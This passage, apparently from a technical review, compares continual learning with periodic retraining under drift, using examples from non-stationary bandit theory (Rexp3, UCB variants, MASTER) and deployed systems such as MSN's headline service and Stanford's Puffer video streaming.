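Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with ten small grid worlds. The worlds have the same squares and moves, but their walls and rewards are in different places. At each step the active world has a 0.1% chance of changing, so a switch comes about once every 1,000 steps. The agent sees which square it is on but not which world it is in.

They compared two versions of Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for each action in each square. After a move, it adjusts the corresponding entry:

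new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate).

The target is the reward just received plus an estimate of the reward that can still follow, and α is the step size. Both versions acted at random 15% of the time to keep exploring. One kept α at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero. The version with the constant step size earned more reward on average over 250 runs.

This follows from the formula. With α at 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old estimate, so after 22 updates the original value makes up less than a tenth of the current one. The table can then adjust to a new world fairly quickly. With α near zero, the entries hardly move, and the agent keeps acting on values learned from a mix of earlier worlds.

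Abel and colleagues call the result "unsurprising", which seems fair. They compared a learner that keeps learning with one that stops for good. The experiment therefore shows that permanently freezing a policy hurts performance when the world keeps switching, but it does not compare continual learning with periodic retraining.

### Tracking in a world that stays the same

More surprisingly, continued learning can help even when the environment doesn't change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) compared converging, in which a learner settles on the single best solution, with tracking, in which it keeps following whatever solution is best at the moment. The paper's simplest example is a world with black and white regions, which Koop's master's thesis, *Investigating Experience* (2008), describes in detail.

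The agent wanders at random among twenty positions, ten of them in a black region and ten in a white one. Now and then it looks at the colour, and before each look it has to predict the probability of black. It has a single weight, w, with which it calculates the prediction y:

y = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ).

After looking, the agent adds α × (s − y) to the weight, where s is 1 for black and 0 for white. Half the positions are black, so the best fixed prediction is 50%. But it moves only one position at a time, so if it has just seen black, it will probably see black again. With α at 4 and a starting prediction of 50%, one black observation raises the prediction to 88% and a second raises it to 92%. A white observation then lowers it to 23%.

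Koop ran 30 trials of 200,000 steps for each setting and scored the second half of each trial by cross-entropy loss, which is zero for a perfect forecast and 0.69 for a constant forecast of 50%. The table gives the loss for the best step size she tried. Its last column shows the probability that a forecaster would have to assign to the correct colour at every step to get the same loss.

| Chance of looking at each step | Best step size | Loss when tracking | Equivalent probability for the correct colour |
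|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.24 | 79% |
| 20% | 4 | 0.45 | 64% |

Tracking beat the best fixed prediction in all three cases, but its advantage shrank when the agent looked less often, because the agent had more time between looks to wander into the other region. Very large step sizes did worse than no tracking because they drove the prediction so close to 0 or 1 that it took many observations to bring it back.

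These results also show that continued learning helps when the agent cannot represent the whole world and the part it is in now resembles the part it will be in next. If each colour were instead decided by a separate coin toss, the agent would be just as short of memory, but a constant forecast of 50% would be best and any tracking would increase the loss.

The second experiment used the board game Go on a small 5 × 5 board. The converging program trained on 250,000 games against itself before the match and then kept its weights fixed. The tracking program began each match with random weights and, before every move, played 10,000 practice games against itself from the current position. Both judged positions by recognising small patterns of stones. The tracking program won 62.5% of 200 games when the patterns covered a single point, and 86.5% when they covered up to 3 × 3 points, using less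 than half its opponent's computing time. It only had to learn which moves were good in the current game, where a move that is good in most games can lose.

The Go result is weaker support for learning during deployment than it may appear. The program learned from simulated games, which it could run because it knew the rules, so its practice was close to looking ahead. A news site can't simulate tomorrow's readers in the same way.

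Koop also reports later results by David Silver, on a 9 × 9 board, that favour combining the two approaches. Against the weakest setting of the program GnuGo, a player with only long-term weights from earlier training won 5% of its games. A player with only short-term weights, learned during the game, won 18%, and a player with both won 32%. For deployed systems, this would suggest keeping a thoroughly trained policy and adding a fast-learning part.

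The best step size depends on the circumstances, as the table shows, so somebody still has to choose it. Sutton and colleagues tested IDBD, an algorithm that adjusts the step size from experience. It had a large long-term effect in the black-and-white world, but only a small one in a comparable problem where the learner could converge. Behdin and colleagues want an agent that works out for itself how much to change, and an agent that sets its own step size comes close to that. But they warn that engineers cannot count on standard tools for this. They cite a finding by Degris and colleagues that RMSProp and Adam, two of the most widely used training methods, adapted step sizes badly even in a simple continual problem.

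### The pendulum

The experiment by Behdin and colleagues adds drift to a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A rigid rod hangs from a hinge at one end, and the agent has to swing it upright and keep it there by applying a twisting force, or torque. At each step, the agent observes the rod's horizontal and vertical position and its angular velocity, ω. The reward is

−(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001A²),

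where θ is the angle away from upright and A is the torque. The best possible reward is zero, for a rod that stands still and upright without any torque.

In the rusting version, the hinge resists movement more and more. The angular velocity changes according to

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + [gravity term + torque term − b(t) × ω(t)] × Δt,

where Δt is the length of a step and b is the damping coefficient. The coefficient grows roughly with the square of time, with some random noise. The damping term is zero when the rod is still, so rust matters mainly when the rod has fallen and the agent has to swing it up again. The agent does not observe b directly.

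The learning agent used Sarsa(λ), a relative of the rule that trained TD-Gammon. The algorithm estimates the future reward of each action and, after every step, shifts its estimates towards the reward received plus its estimate for the next action. The parameter λ, here 0.95, controls how far back each correction reaches. The agent chose among seven levels of torque. It calculated its estimates by tile coding, in which several overlapping grids cover the possible observations. Each observation falls into one tile of every grid, and the estimate is the sum of those tiles' weights. The step size stayed at 0.1.

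Behdin and colleagues ran this agent for a single episode of 250,000 steps without resetting the rod. For the train-then-fix comparison, they saved a checkpoint of its policy every 30,000 steps and ran these checkpoints without further updates. They repeated the experiment 30 times, and also ran it with a pendulum that does not rust.

With the ordinary pendulum, the later frozen checkpoints did as well as the agent that kept learning, so freezing the policy did no harm by itself. With the rusting pendulum, those checkpoints got worse as the damping increased, while the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. According to Behdin and colleagues, a policy trained with a smooth hinge had never learned the larger torques needed to recover with a stiff one.

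The experiment shows less about periodic retraining. The curve for the frozen policies changes colour with the time of each checkpoint, so it appears to combine up to eight policies, each replacing the last. That would make it a simple form of periodic replacement with an untuned interval. The damping grows roughly with the square of time, so it increases about fifteen times as much between steps 210,000 and 240,000 as in the first 30,000 steps. An interval that works early on may be much too long near the end. The gap between the two agents would probably be smaller with a new checkpoint every 3,000 steps, and with one at every step, they would be using the same policy.

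The checkpoints also required no extra training, because they were saved from the agent that was already learning. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the benefits of continual learning or retraining justify the resources each would use. Because the agent's estimates are simple sums of weights, the result may not carry over to deep neural networks, which can lose the ability to learn during long training. Behdin and colleagues also did not tune the step size, and they say doing so might narrow the gap.

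The comparison could also have included a fixed policy that had trained on hinges of varying stiffness and could remember its recent actions. Such a policy could detect that the rod was moving less than expected and push harder. Robotics researchers use a similar method, domain randomisation, in which they vary the simulator's physics during training so that the policy can cope with a range of conditions. Behdin and colleagues accept that such training gives a policy a better start, but argue that it covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. They are right about a hinge that keeps rusting without limit, but a well-chosen range might be enough if an engineer oils the hinge every spring.

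### Retraining is also a way of learning

Behdin and colleagues raise the objection that periodic retraining is also a learning rule, which could undo much of their case. The objection is correct under Abel and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether the updates ever end, not on how often they happen. If a news site builds a new headline picker every January and never stops doing so, the site and its picker together count as a continual learner because they never settle on one policy. An agent that updates after every click for ten years and then freezes does not count as one. The formal argument therefore rules out freezing a policy for good, but it does not favour constant small updates over a yearly rebuild.

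The paper's best-known figure cannot settle the matter either, because its two curves show what Behdin and colleagues expect and are not based on measurements. One is a sawtooth for periodic retraining, and the other represents a continual learner that decides when and how to update. Behdin and colleagues accept that both represent valid learning rules.

They reply that people usually control retraining from outside the agent. They expect this to matter most where people know little, as in exploring other planets, or where performance has no ceiling, as in share trading.

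The reply is right that a manager who checks the click rate once a month cannot respond to a change that lasts three days. But this is a reason to automate retraining, as Oda did, and Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining triggered by the agent itself can be continual learning. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about how often to update and whether to start from the current weights. The answers depend on the resources an update requires and the speed of drift.

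Human involvement also has advantages that the reply doesn't mention. When a publisher's goals change, a continual learner will keep maximising clicks until somebody changes its reward. People may know about an election or a new law weeks before either affects the data.

Counting costs also changes what "never stop" means. Abel and colleagues leave the measure of performance open, so designers can subtract the cost of computing and testing from the reward. The best agent might then leave its weights alone for weeks at a time. If the deployment has a known end, the best agent may stop altogether, because a late update has too little time left to recover its cost. Regol and colleagues found a limit on worthwhile retrainings for the same reason.

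The practical advice of Behdin and colleagues is more cautious than their thesis. They cite Lyft's ride matching and Cursor's code suggestions as evidence that learning in use can be worthwhile, and they respond to safety concerns by noting that fixed policies decay too. But they suggest that, before investing in continual learning, a team ask whether the system still receives feedback, whether its performance declines without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If all three are true, and only then, they say the team is losing performance by fixing its policy. A news site whose nightly retraining is cheap and keeps up with its readers would answer no to the last question, so it would have little reason to switch.

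## Restarting or gradually forgetting: results for a drifting estimate and a changing bandit

For simple learners, we can calculate exactly how much is lost by retraining periodically instead of updating continually, though nobody can do this for a news site that retrains its headline picker every night instead of updating it after every click. The simplest learner estimates a single drifting number, and a few lines of algebra give the error of each way of keeping the estimate current.

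### Tracking one drifting number

Suppose the site estimates how many minutes readers typically spend on an election story. The true figure follows a random walk, changing each day by a random amount with variance q. Each day the site takes one measurement of it, with a random error of variance r. The site then moves its estimate towards the measurement by a fixed fraction of the gap, the step size α, as Q-learning did in the grid worlds.

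Let M be the average squared error of the estimate just before the next measurement arrives. Each correction shrinks the old error to (1 − α) of its size but brings in α times the measurement error, and then the true figure moves again. These contributions are independent, so their variances add:

next M = (1 − α)²M + α²r + q.

After many days M settles at the value where both sides are equal,

M = (q + α²r)/(α(2 − α)).

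With q = 0.01 and r = 1, the true figure moves by about 0.1 minutes a day and a measurement is typically off by a minute. A step size of α = 0.1 then gives M = 0.02/0.19, or about 0.105, so the estimate is typically off by a third of a minute. The best step size, 0.095, gives nearly the same error.

Suppose the site copies this estimate into its planning software once every 30 days. The copy's error starts at 0.105 and grows by 0.01 a day, reaching 0.395 on the last day, for an average of 0.25. The table compares this with other methods, using the best window and the best restart interval for these values of q and r.

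| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Daily correction, α = 0.1 | 0.105 |
| Average of the last 17 measurements | 0.121 |
| Average that starts again every 45 days | 0.18 |
| The α = 0.1 estimate, copied every 30 days and frozen in between | 0.25 |
| Daily correction, α = 0.5 | 0.35 |

For this kind of drift, gradual forgetting works better than restarting, because a restarted average has almost no data for its first few days. The daily learner with α = 0.5 updates more often than the monthly copy but does worse, because each update is so large that half of the measurement error goes into its estimate.

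Without drift (q = 0), the error of the learner with α = 0.1 stays at 0.053 indefinitely, the same as for an average of only 19 measurements. A plain average of all n measurements has an error of r/n, which falls to 0.001 after 1,000 days and tends to zero. If the number does not change, the site should let the step size shrink to zero or stop after enough measurements.

The answer is almost the same when drift is very slow. If q is 0.0001, the best step size is about 0.01 and the error is 0.010. Freezing that estimate for 30 days at a time raises the average error to only 0.0115, while a daily learner that still used α = 0.1 would have an error of 0.053. Freezing adds little error when the drift between two refreshes is small compared with the error the estimate already has.

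The results also depend on whether the figure drifts gradually or jumps. Suppose it jumps once every 1,000 days and stays constant in between, and each jump has the same variance as 1,000 small daily moves combined. The daily learner with α = 0.1 again has an average error of 0.105. A site that learned of each jump immediately and started a new average would have an error of about 0.017. Restarting therefore works better when changes are rare and sudden, as long as the site detects them.

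### A bandit whose rewards change

The site in this example gets its measurement no matter what it does. A system that picks headlines gets less information, because it records clicks only for the story it shows. Researchers study this difficulty as the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. With each pull, the gambler can try to earn money from the arm that looks best (exploitation) or learn about another (exploration).

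The gambler can explore less and less if payouts never change. But when they do, an arm that paid badly in May may be the best in June, and the gambler will find out only by trying it again. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) gives the example of websites that choose content for their visitors, since the most interesting news stories change over time.

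Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure the amount of change with a variation budget. If μ(t, k) is the average reward of arm k at step t, the total variation over T steps is

sum over t of [the largest |μ(t+1, k) − μ(t, k)| among all arms k],

and the budget V is an upper limit on this sum. For example, if one story's click rate rises from 2% to 7% and nothing else changes, this uses up 0.05 of the budget, whether the rise takes a month or a minute. They measure regret against an imaginary player who always knows which arm is best at that moment.

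### Restarting on a schedule

Their algorithm, Rexp3, runs a standard bandit method called Exp3 and regularly wipes its memory. Exp3 gives each arm a weight, initially 1. It usually picks arms with probabilities proportional to their weights, but with a small probability γ it picks one completely at random. After a reward, it multiplies the chosen arm's weight by

exp(γ × reward/(K × the probability of choosing that arm)),

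where K is the number of arms. Dividing by the probability makes up for arms that it seldom tries, so a click on a story shown 5% of the time counts twenty times. After Δ steps, Rexp3 sets all the weights back to 1. The length of each batch is

Δ = (K log K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3), rounded up.

A site with 10 stories, a million visits and V = 1 would restart about every 28,000 visits. With eight times as much variation, it would restart four times as often.

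The batch length balances two losses. Ignoring K, Exp3 loses about √Δ clicks in each batch compared with always showing the batch's best single story, which adds up to T/√Δ over all T/Δ batches. But that story may fall behind during the batch, which loses at most about V × Δ more clicks in total. The sum is smallest when Δ is about (T/V)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3). This is the familiar balance between staleness and the cost of retraining, with the clicks lost while relearning taking the place of that cost.

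No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Besbes and colleagues prove this using a bandit that also changes in batches, each Δ steps long. In each batch, every arm pays off with probability 1/2, except for one randomly chosen arm that pays off with probability 1/2 + ε. They set ε to about 1/√Δ. Estimating a payout rate from Δ pulls leaves an error of about that size, so no player can reliably find the good arm before the batch ends. The player loses about ε per step, or T/√Δ in total. Each new batch uses up ε of the budget, and the shortest batch that fits the budget is again about (T/V)^(2/3) steps long, so every player's regret is at least of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

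This lower bound applies to every algorithm, including one that updates after each click and never restarts. By this standard, no algorithm beats scheduled restarts by more than constant and logarithmic factors. But the proof relies on an environment where nothing learned in one batch helps in the next, and few real audiences behave like that.

At this rate, the average loss per visit shrinks towards zero if V stays the same while T grows. But if readers' tastes keep changing at a steady pace, V grows in proportion to T. Besbes and colleagues point out that regret then also grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per visit never disappears, like the error of 0.105 in the tracking example.

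They also simulated two arms whose payouts rose and fell in opposite directions, with V = 3 and up to 40,000 steps. Rexp3's regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When they let V grow as √T, the predicted growth was T^0.83, but the regret grew as T^0.92. The theory describes long runs up to an unknown constant, and even tens of thousands of steps may be too few for it to predict growth well.

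Real drift may also be easier to handle than the worst case. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) reports that a policy designed for payouts that change smoothly did consistently better than Rexp3 on both artificial and real data.

### Windows and discounts

A bandit algorithm can also forget old rewards without restarting. Garivier and Moulines study two ways of doing this, both based on the upper confidence bound (UCB) method. UCB gives each arm a score, which is its average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and plays the arm with the highest score. The bonus is proportional to

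√(log t / number of times the arm has been played),

so an arm that UCB has hardly tried gets a large bonus.

Sliding-window UCB calculates each arm's average and bonus from only the last τ plays. Discounted UCB keeps every play but multiplies its weight by a factor γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, a click from 100 visits ago counts 37% as much as a new one. In both methods, the evidence about an unplayed arm shrinks, so its bonus grows and the algorithm eventually tries it again.

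Ordinary UCB lacks this protection. Its regret grows only as log T when payouts stay fixed, because it rarely plays bad arms. Garivier and Moulines prove that any policy this efficient has regret of at least order T/log T when payouts can change abruptly, which is nearly as bad as losing a fixed amount on every visit. If a picker shows a poor story only a few dozen times in a million visits, it may take tens of thousands of visits to discover that the story has become the best one.

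Garivier and Moulines show that, for a limited number of abrupt changes, both forgetting methods keep the regret close to order √T, and that no policy can do better than order √T. The window has a slightly better guarantee than the discount, whereas the discount did better in the tracking example. This is probably because a window completely discards old payouts after τ steps, which helps after a jump but wastes useful data under slow drift.

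The engineer still has to choose how fast to forget. In their bound for discounted UCB, the best value of 1 − γ is proportional to the square root of the number of changes divided by T, so setting it requires knowing how many changes to expect. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2018) addresses this problem for bandits whose rewards depend on several features of each action. The paper's sliding-window method has regret of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3) if the engineer knows V. If not, a second bandit algorithm can try different window lengths and favour those that yield more reward.

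When V is unknown, their guarantee rises to order V^(1/4)T^(3/4). For a million steps and a budget V of about 1, that is roughly 32,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The lower figure comes from the V^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate, and Wei and Luo later reported a technical flaw in several published proofs of that rate for this type of bandit. The corrected bounds were only of order V^(1/4)T^(3/4).

### Restarting only after a change

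*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents MASTER, a method that does not require knowing the amount of drift in advance. MASTER runs a base algorithm that works well when nothing changes, such as UCB, and restarts it when the rewards suggest that the environment has changed.

Some changes are easy to notice. If the story that the picker shows most often goes out of fashion, clicks fall below the base algorithm's prediction. MASTER compares actual clicks with that prediction and restarts if the shortfall is too large to be chance.

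It is harder to notice that a neglected story has become popular. To detect this, MASTER sometimes starts a fresh copy of the base algorithm, which explores from scratch. The base algorithm gives optimistic estimates of the best reward available, which should stay above what any copy can earn. If a fresh copy earns clearly more than the lowest of these estimates, some arm must have improved, and MASTER restarts.

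The copies run for different lengths of time, chosen partly at random. For example, a block of 1,024 steps has 16 slots of 64 steps, and with UCB each slot has about a one-in-four chance of starting a copy. Short copies detect large changes quickly, and long copies can detect small ones. At any moment, only the copy with the shortest planned run makes decisions and learns, while the others wait.

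Wei and Luo prove that the regret is at most of order the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T, ignoring logarithms, where L is one more than the number of changes. They say that outside the simplest bandits, earlier methods with a fixed restart interval, window or discount reached at best L^(1/3)T^(2/3), even if the engineer knew L. With L = 10 and T = 1,000,000, that is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for √(LT). As in the tracking example, detection does better because a fixed schedule keeps discarding good data between rare changes.

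Those comparisons ignore constants and logarithms, which are enormous. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) include them in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* and prove that MASTER's tests can never trigger a restart in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion steps, however drastic the change. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for a bandit with two arms, the minimum is 143 billion steps, which a news site with a million visits a day would reach after about 390 years.

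The guarantee becomes meaningful even later, when T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. Before then, MASTER's bound on the loss exceeds T, which is the most any algorithm can lose in T steps if each reward lies between 0 and 1. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random times. In simulations of bandits with abrupt changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues found that methods with standard change detectors, which need far less evidence to signal a change, consistently beat both MASTER and random restarts.

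*DARLING* (2026) combines change detection with reinforcement learning, and describes restarting after a detected change as particularly natural when changes are rare but large. Proofs for such methods usually assume that every change is large enough to detect, a weakness that *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) examines. A series of changes, each too small to detect, can leave a policy badly out of date.

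### Training time and pauses

Bandit theory treats updates as instantaneous, but training a larger policy takes time. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to reach a moving box. In ten seconds, the robot can observe the box ten times and update its policy once after each observation, which gives it a good idea of the box's path but a poor policy for reaching it. It can instead observe the box four times and update its policy three times after each observation, which gives it a better policy but a less accurate idea of the path.

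Lee and colleagues derive the training time that minimises an upper bound on regret. Without drift, the agent should spend all its time training. With drift, the best training time is limited and depends on how fast the environment changes. They also tried five training times on a simulated robot whose goal kept changing, and the second longest was close to the best. They used only one speed of change, so the experiment supports the claim that a best training time exists but does not test how it varies with drift.

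Their agent also forecasts how the environment will change and trains for the forecast conditions. On a simulated swimming robot it clearly beat three methods without an explicit model of the environment, but on a hopping robot it came last at the slowest speed of change, with an average reward of 92.8 compared with 95.4 to 98.4 for the other three. These results are more mixed than their claim that the agent consistently beat the three methods apart from in two tests based on real data.

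*Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent should sometimes stop updating even if it could continue. Suppose a site expects readers to switch from election stories to football by the end of the month, but does not know which day. If the picker keeps training for the forecast, it may drop election stories while readers still want them. If it adjusts too slowly, it will still show them after the switch. A pause can keep the policy from changing before readers do.

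That is a sensible argument about agents that act on forecasts, but the mathematics is less convincing. Lee and colleagues divide each interval into a period of updating and a period of holding the policy fixed, and show that pausing lowers an upper bound on one part of the regret. That part measures how far the environment has moved since the start of each period. In their six-step example, this measure is 3 if the agent updates throughout, and 1 if it updates for four steps and pauses for two. By the same definition, it would also be 3 if the agent paused throughout. The measurement restarts with each period, so at least some of the gain comes from dividing the interval and would appear whatever the policy did.

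The experiments are therefore better evidence. On two simulated robots with changing rewards, an agent that forecast and sometimes paused its updates usually earned more reward than a standard agent without forecasts. Among the forecasting agents, those that updated constantly did not always do best. This shows that constant updating can be a mistake, but not that pausing generally helps. According to the theory, an agent in an unchanging environment should not pause.

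### From bandits to neural networks

The lower bound of Besbes and colleagues also applies to neural networks. It depends on how little each click reveals about which story is best, so a larger model or a better training method cannot avoid it. If a site's readers changed as unpredictably as in that proof, a continually learning network would lose about as many clicks as a simple algorithm that restarts on schedule.

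The performance guarantees do not carry over to deep networks in the same way. Wei and Luo's method needs a base algorithm that gives optimistic reward estimates with a proven limit on their error. Such algorithms exist for problems small enough to list in a table and for rewards that are simple functions of known features, but the usual methods of training deep networks have no such proofs.

A bandit algorithm that restarts loses only a handful of estimates, which it can relearn from a few thousand clicks. A large network that restarts also loses its knowledge of language or images, most of which is still correct after readers' tastes change. The theory leaves out this loss because it analyzes the worst case, in which past data is useless.

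Discarding everything a system has learned can be wasteful even in much smaller systems. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) criticises the RestartQ-UCB algorithm for forgetting everything at fixed times, whether or not its policy still suits the environment. Letting the algorithm keep part of what it had learned, or restart only when necessary, reduced regret by 91% in the best case. A gain that large suggests that a restart schedule with a near-optimal guarantee can still be far from the best choice in a particular environment.

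In favor of restarting, Gerogiannis and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Peng and Papadimitriou that, in the worst case, adapting an existing solution to a changed environment can take at least as much computation as starting again. For a deployed network, the choice between adapting and restarting depends on how much of its old knowledge is still useful and whether it can still learn quickly after long training. Slow learning after long training is not a problem for bandit algorithms, because updating an average is as easy after a million clicks as after ten.

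## News recommendation and video streaming: how quickly a frozen policy goes stale

Bandit theory describes how drift limits any learner, but not how fast a real audience changes. Two experiments from the 2010s measured how quickly working systems go stale, with very different results. On Microsoft's news site MSN, a policy for choosing headlines performed a quarter worse than a fresh one within a day. On Puffer, a television-streaming site at Stanford University, researchers could not distinguish a predictor trained in February from one retrained daily in August.

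### Choosing headlines on MSN

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a close counterpart to the headline picker. In early 2016 the service became MSN's default way to order home-page stories for logged-in readers. Editors selected and ranked the available stories, usually a few dozen. The service then chose one for the most prominent position, using facts such as the reader's age, location and past clicks and each story's topic, with a click as the reward.

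The service picked a story at random 33% of the time and otherwise followed its current policy. It logged each choice along with the facts it had used, the reward, and the probability of making that choice. A learner used these records to update a linear model, and MSN's servers received a new version every five minutes.

The logged probabilities make it possible to estimate how well a policy would have done without showing it to anyone. The learner finds the occasions when that policy would have made the same choice as the service, and calculates

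estimated reward = (1/N) × sum of (reward / probability of the choice) over those occasions,

where N is the total number of logged choices. Dividing by the probability is the same correction that Exp3 uses. The estimate lets engineers compare a great many policies on one set of records, whereas an ordinary A/B test has to show each policy to its own group of readers.

Earlier machine-learning systems at MSN had failed to beat the editors' ranking. In a live two-week test, the Decision Service raised the click rate by more than 25% in one segment of the page and by 5.3% in another with ten times the traffic. Agarwal and colleagues also replayed a day of logged data to see how fast the service learned. The new policy overtook the editors' ranking after 65,000 interactions and finished the day 42% ahead. At 1,000 requests a second, 65,000 interactions take about a minute. The live service would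 have needed at least ten minutes, because it waited that long to see whether a user clicked before it learned from a choice.

To measure how a policy decays without updates, the researchers trained one on a single day's data and tested it on the next two days. On day 2 its click rate was 73% of that of a policy trained on day 2, and on day 3 it was only 46% of that of a policy trained on day 3. If those fresh policies were 42% better than the editors, as in the replay, the old policy would have been about 4% better than the editors on day 2 and 35% worse on day 3. The editors are hard to beat with an old policy because they keep responding to the news.

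The loss of 27 percentage points a day is consistent with the linear decline in the simple sawtooth model, though two data points are little evidence for any shape. At that rate, if each retraining cost what 1% of a day's clicks are worth, the formula for the best retraining interval would give about six and a half hours.

The test probably overstates what a live learner would gain. Each fresh policy was trained on the same day it was scored on, while a live learner starts each day without any data on that day's news. The old policy was also trained on only one day, so some of its loss may come from narrow training data. Three days is also a small sample, and one big news event could have changed what most readers clicked on.

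On MSN, the service learned all day, but its step size shrank as it learned, so the engineers reset the step size every day. The service thus combined continual updates with a periodic restart. This restart was milder than Rexp3's, because resetting the step size makes the weights easier to change without erasing them. On Complex, another site that used the service to recommend articles and videos, the step size stayed constant.

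Fast learning made the service more sensitive to the order in which clicks arrived. Readers often click on sensational headlines quickly, so a learner that updated on clicks as they came in could temporarily overrate those stories. The service therefore waited ten minutes before using any result. When the clicks for two popular articles arrived early in a simulation, the policy appeared 1.3 times as good in training as it was in testing. With a constant step size, the ratio rose to 1.7.

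Traffic also limits how quickly a learner can adapt. Complex had only about 35,000 events a day, so collecting the 65,000 interactions that were enough on MSN would have taken nearly two days. If its readers' interests had changed as fast as those of MSN's readers, much of that data would have been out of date by then. The service still beat Complex's editors by more than 30%, so the readers' interests probably changed more slowly or took fewer examples to learn.

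### Predicting download times on Puffer

*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) describes Puffer, a site that streamed six broadcast television channels for free so that researchers could test methods of choosing video quality on real viewers. Puffer cut each programme into chunks of about two seconds and prepared ten versions of each, from small and blurry to large and sharp. For each chunk, software chooses which version to send. If that version is too large for the viewer's connection, the video stalls.

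The researchers' method, Fugu, uses a neural network to predict how long each version would take to arrive. A separate planner, which does not learn, uses these predictions to choose versions for the next five chunks, balancing a sharp picture against the risk of stalls and abrupt changes in quality. It makes a new plan after sending each chunk.

The network's inputs include the sizes and delivery times of the last eight chunks and the server's latest measurements of the connection. It outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of delivery time. Yan and colleagues retrained it every day on the previous 14 days of data, starting from the previous day's weights. Each retraining took about six hours on a server with 48 processor cores.

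In the main experiment, which covered about seven months of 2019, Puffer randomly assigned viewers to Fugu or one of four other methods, without telling them which. Video stalled for 0.12% of the time with Fugu and 0.19% with a simple rule based on how much video the viewer had already downloaded. Fugu's picture quality was slightly better than the simple rule's. With one other method, video stalled for 0.10% of the time, but the picture quality was worse than Fugu's.

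The researchers then tested whether daily retraining was necessary. From 7 to 30 August 2019, they compared the current network with versions they had trained in February, March, April and May. They collected 106 to 131 days of viewing time for each version and could not detect a significant difference between any of them. They concluded that daily retraining "appears to be overkill".

This was a randomised comparison on real viewers, but it was not very precise because stalls are rare. Only 3% of streams in the main experiment had any. Even with 1.75 years of viewing time per method, the 95% margin of error for the share of time spent stalled was between ±10% and ±17% of its value. Such margins usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so with 120 days of viewing time they would be roughly ±23% to ±39%. Daily retraining could therefore have reduced stalls by a quarter without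 the trial detecting it.

The trial was large enough to detect a severe decline. When Yan and colleagues replaced the neural network with a linear model, the share of time spent stalled was two to five times as high, and 107 days of viewing were enough to show the difference. The trial therefore rules out decay at anything close to MSN's rate, but not a loss of a few per cent a month.

The source of the training data mattered much more than its age. Another version of Fugu, trained in an emulator (software that imitates internet connections), performed far worse with real viewers than every other method.

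### Almost 900 days of daily retraining

*On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) later extended the same comparison to almost 900 days of Puffer data. On average, the version retrained daily had 0.17% better picture quality and 4.17% less stall time than the version that was never retrained. But the difference in stall time varied widely. In some months the retrained version stalled only half as much as the fixed one, and in others twice as much.

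Dietmüller and colleagues think the main problem was the choice of training examples. Fugu trained on random samples from the previous two weeks. Because most video sessions are similar, these samples contained few of the unusual connections on which stalls tend to occur. Only some months' samples happened to include useful rare cases. Doubling the number of random samples had virtually no effect.

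Their alternative, Memento, keeps a training set of limited size, chosen to cover as many different situations as possible. It groups similar examples and measures how crowded each part of the set is. When the set is too large, it mostly discards examples from crowded parts. For example, it would be likely to drop one of many sessions on a fast home connection but would probably keep a rare one over satellite. It then estimates how much the set's coverage has changed since the last training and retrains only if the change is large enough.

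They chose this measure because selecting examples by the size of the model's error worked badly. In one test, they retrained the network on a million examples picked from five million. Favouring the examples with the largest errors improved its performance on difficult cases but worsened it on most others. Favouring examples from less crowded parts of the data improved performance on rare cases with little harm to the common ones.

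Memento retrained only seven times in nine months on Puffer. Its video stalled 14% less than with the fixed network, while picture quality fell by 0.13%. The trial collected ten years of viewing data. If each version supplied half of it, the margins of error that Yan and colleagues reported would imply an uncertainty of roughly 8 to 14 percentage points in the comparison. The reduction in stalling is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

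This result weakens the case for frequent retraining more than the case for retraining at all. However, a gain from retraining does not prove the old network was stale. Memento's network had learned from a better collection of rare cases, and it might have beaten the fixed one even if the internet had not changed. To separate the effect of better data from that of staleness, researchers would have to train a network on equally varied old data and freeze it.

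### Shorter intervals in advertising and recommendation

Online advertising has so many users that companies care about small improvements. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a system for more than 750 million daily users and over a million advertisers. Combining decision trees with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, improved click predictions by more than 3% over either method alone, which the paper describes as a significant gain for the whole system.

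Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of the update interval in *Monolith*, a paper describing a recommendation system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They trained a model on the first five days of a public seven-day dataset of advertising clicks, then continued training it through the last two. At regular intervals, they copied its latest weights to the version that made predictions. They compared these predictions with those of a model that stopped learning after the first five days. The table gives the AUC for each interval as a percentage.

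| Interval between updates | With updates | Without updates |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| About 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
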